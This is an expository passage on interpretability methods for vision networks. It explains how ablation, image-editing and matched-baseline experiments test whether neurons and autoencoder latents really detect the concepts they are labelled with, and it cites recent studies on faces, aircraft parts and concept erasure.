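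An experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that a filter can become more active where its concept is absent. They altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for people to notice, but enough for the network to classify it as a bedroom. Filters for beds and sofas became more active in places where there was no bed or sofa. The network's classification matched the activity of these filters rather than the contents of the photograph.

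To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove the concept from the picture as well as the filter from the network. They would take photographs of bedrooms, make copies with the bed edited out, and record the network's score for "bedroom" with the filter on and off. These invented scores show what each explanation predicts:

| | Filter on | Filter off | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 8 | 5 | 3 |
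| No bed, if the filter helps by detecting beds | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| No bed, if the filter helps by detecting other things | 7 | 4 | 3 |

If the filter helps by detecting beds, removing it should not hurt the network's performance on images from which the bed has been edited out. If performance drops as much as it did with the bed present, the label does not explain why the filter matters. A smaller drop would suggest that the filter helps partly by detecting beds and partly in some other way. Editing out something else of similar size would show whether the editing itself disturbs the network.

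Switching the filter off only where the bed is, and then only elsewhere, would avoid editing, but it assumes that a filter responds in the same place as whatever caused the response. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) found that this assumption often fails in a vision transformer. The patches where a latent was active were a much poorer guide to what had activated it than patches found by tracing its activation back to the input.

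### What recent experiments control for

Some recent studies edit or generate pictures and measure how the neuron responds. *LINE* (2026) used an image-editing model to remove a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another, and the activations of the neurons with those labels fell almost to zero. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), Ji, Hu and colleagues argue that ablation identifies the neurons a network relies on but can't verify their labels. They generate pictures from a label and check how often the neuron fires. One ResNet-18 neuron fired on 98% of pictures of a "curly dense coat" but on only 26% of pictures of "small round beards", another label suggested by its top images. These percentages are only hit rates, and neither study's test measures whether the neuron affects the network's answer.

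Other studies remove units and check that the damage is specific. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) studied a model that takes in images, sound and text. They identified face units by comparing responses to faces and to objects. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision part reduced face identification almost to zero but largely spared identification of bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for any of those other categories left face identification almost intact. *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for units selective for written words. Removing them impaired reading but not general comprehension, and removing random units did not have this effect.

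These controls rule out general damage to the network, but the face units might still respond to something that usually accompanies faces, such as hair. The units were also weak detectors individually. Their average response to faces was only 0.36 standard deviations higher than their average response to other things. If the responses follow bell curves, a face would activate such a unit more strongly than another stimulus only about 60% of the time. A group of units can therefore be essential for recognising faces even if its members often fail to distinguish faces from other things.

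Random units are also a weak baseline if they are rarely active, because removing them has little effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of language models, compared its chosen latents with random sets that were active about as often and as strongly. In one task, removing nine chosen latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. The same matching would improve ablation experiments on vision models.

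In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a ConvNeXt that identifies families of aircraft, changing the picture and the network separately. Sharma chose eight autoencoder latents that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear, cockpits and biplane struts, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most.

| Change | Fall in the correct family's score | Predictions changed |
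|---|---|---|
| Blur the area around the latent's response | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Switch the latent off everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Switch a random latent off everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

Blurring the area had about 46 times the effect of removing the latent. The blurred area covers up to nine of the image's 49 patches, so it contains much more than a strut or a wheel. The network uses something in that area, but it hardly depends on the one latent that appears to match the part. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several latents and proposes removing related ones together.

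Removing one group of neurons can affect other concepts, because groups for different concepts can share neurons. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) switched off image-generator neurons that a search had linked to particular concepts. The generator still drew dogs without its 14 "dog" neurons. Switching off its 23 "Van Gogh" neurons removed the painter's style but also changed pictures of unrelated concepts.

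*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compared the sets of units for 40 concepts in a similar generator. For some pairs of concepts from different categories, the overlap (units in both sets divided by units in at least one) was as high as 0.71. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share 83% of their members, so removing the units for one concept also removes most of the units for the other.
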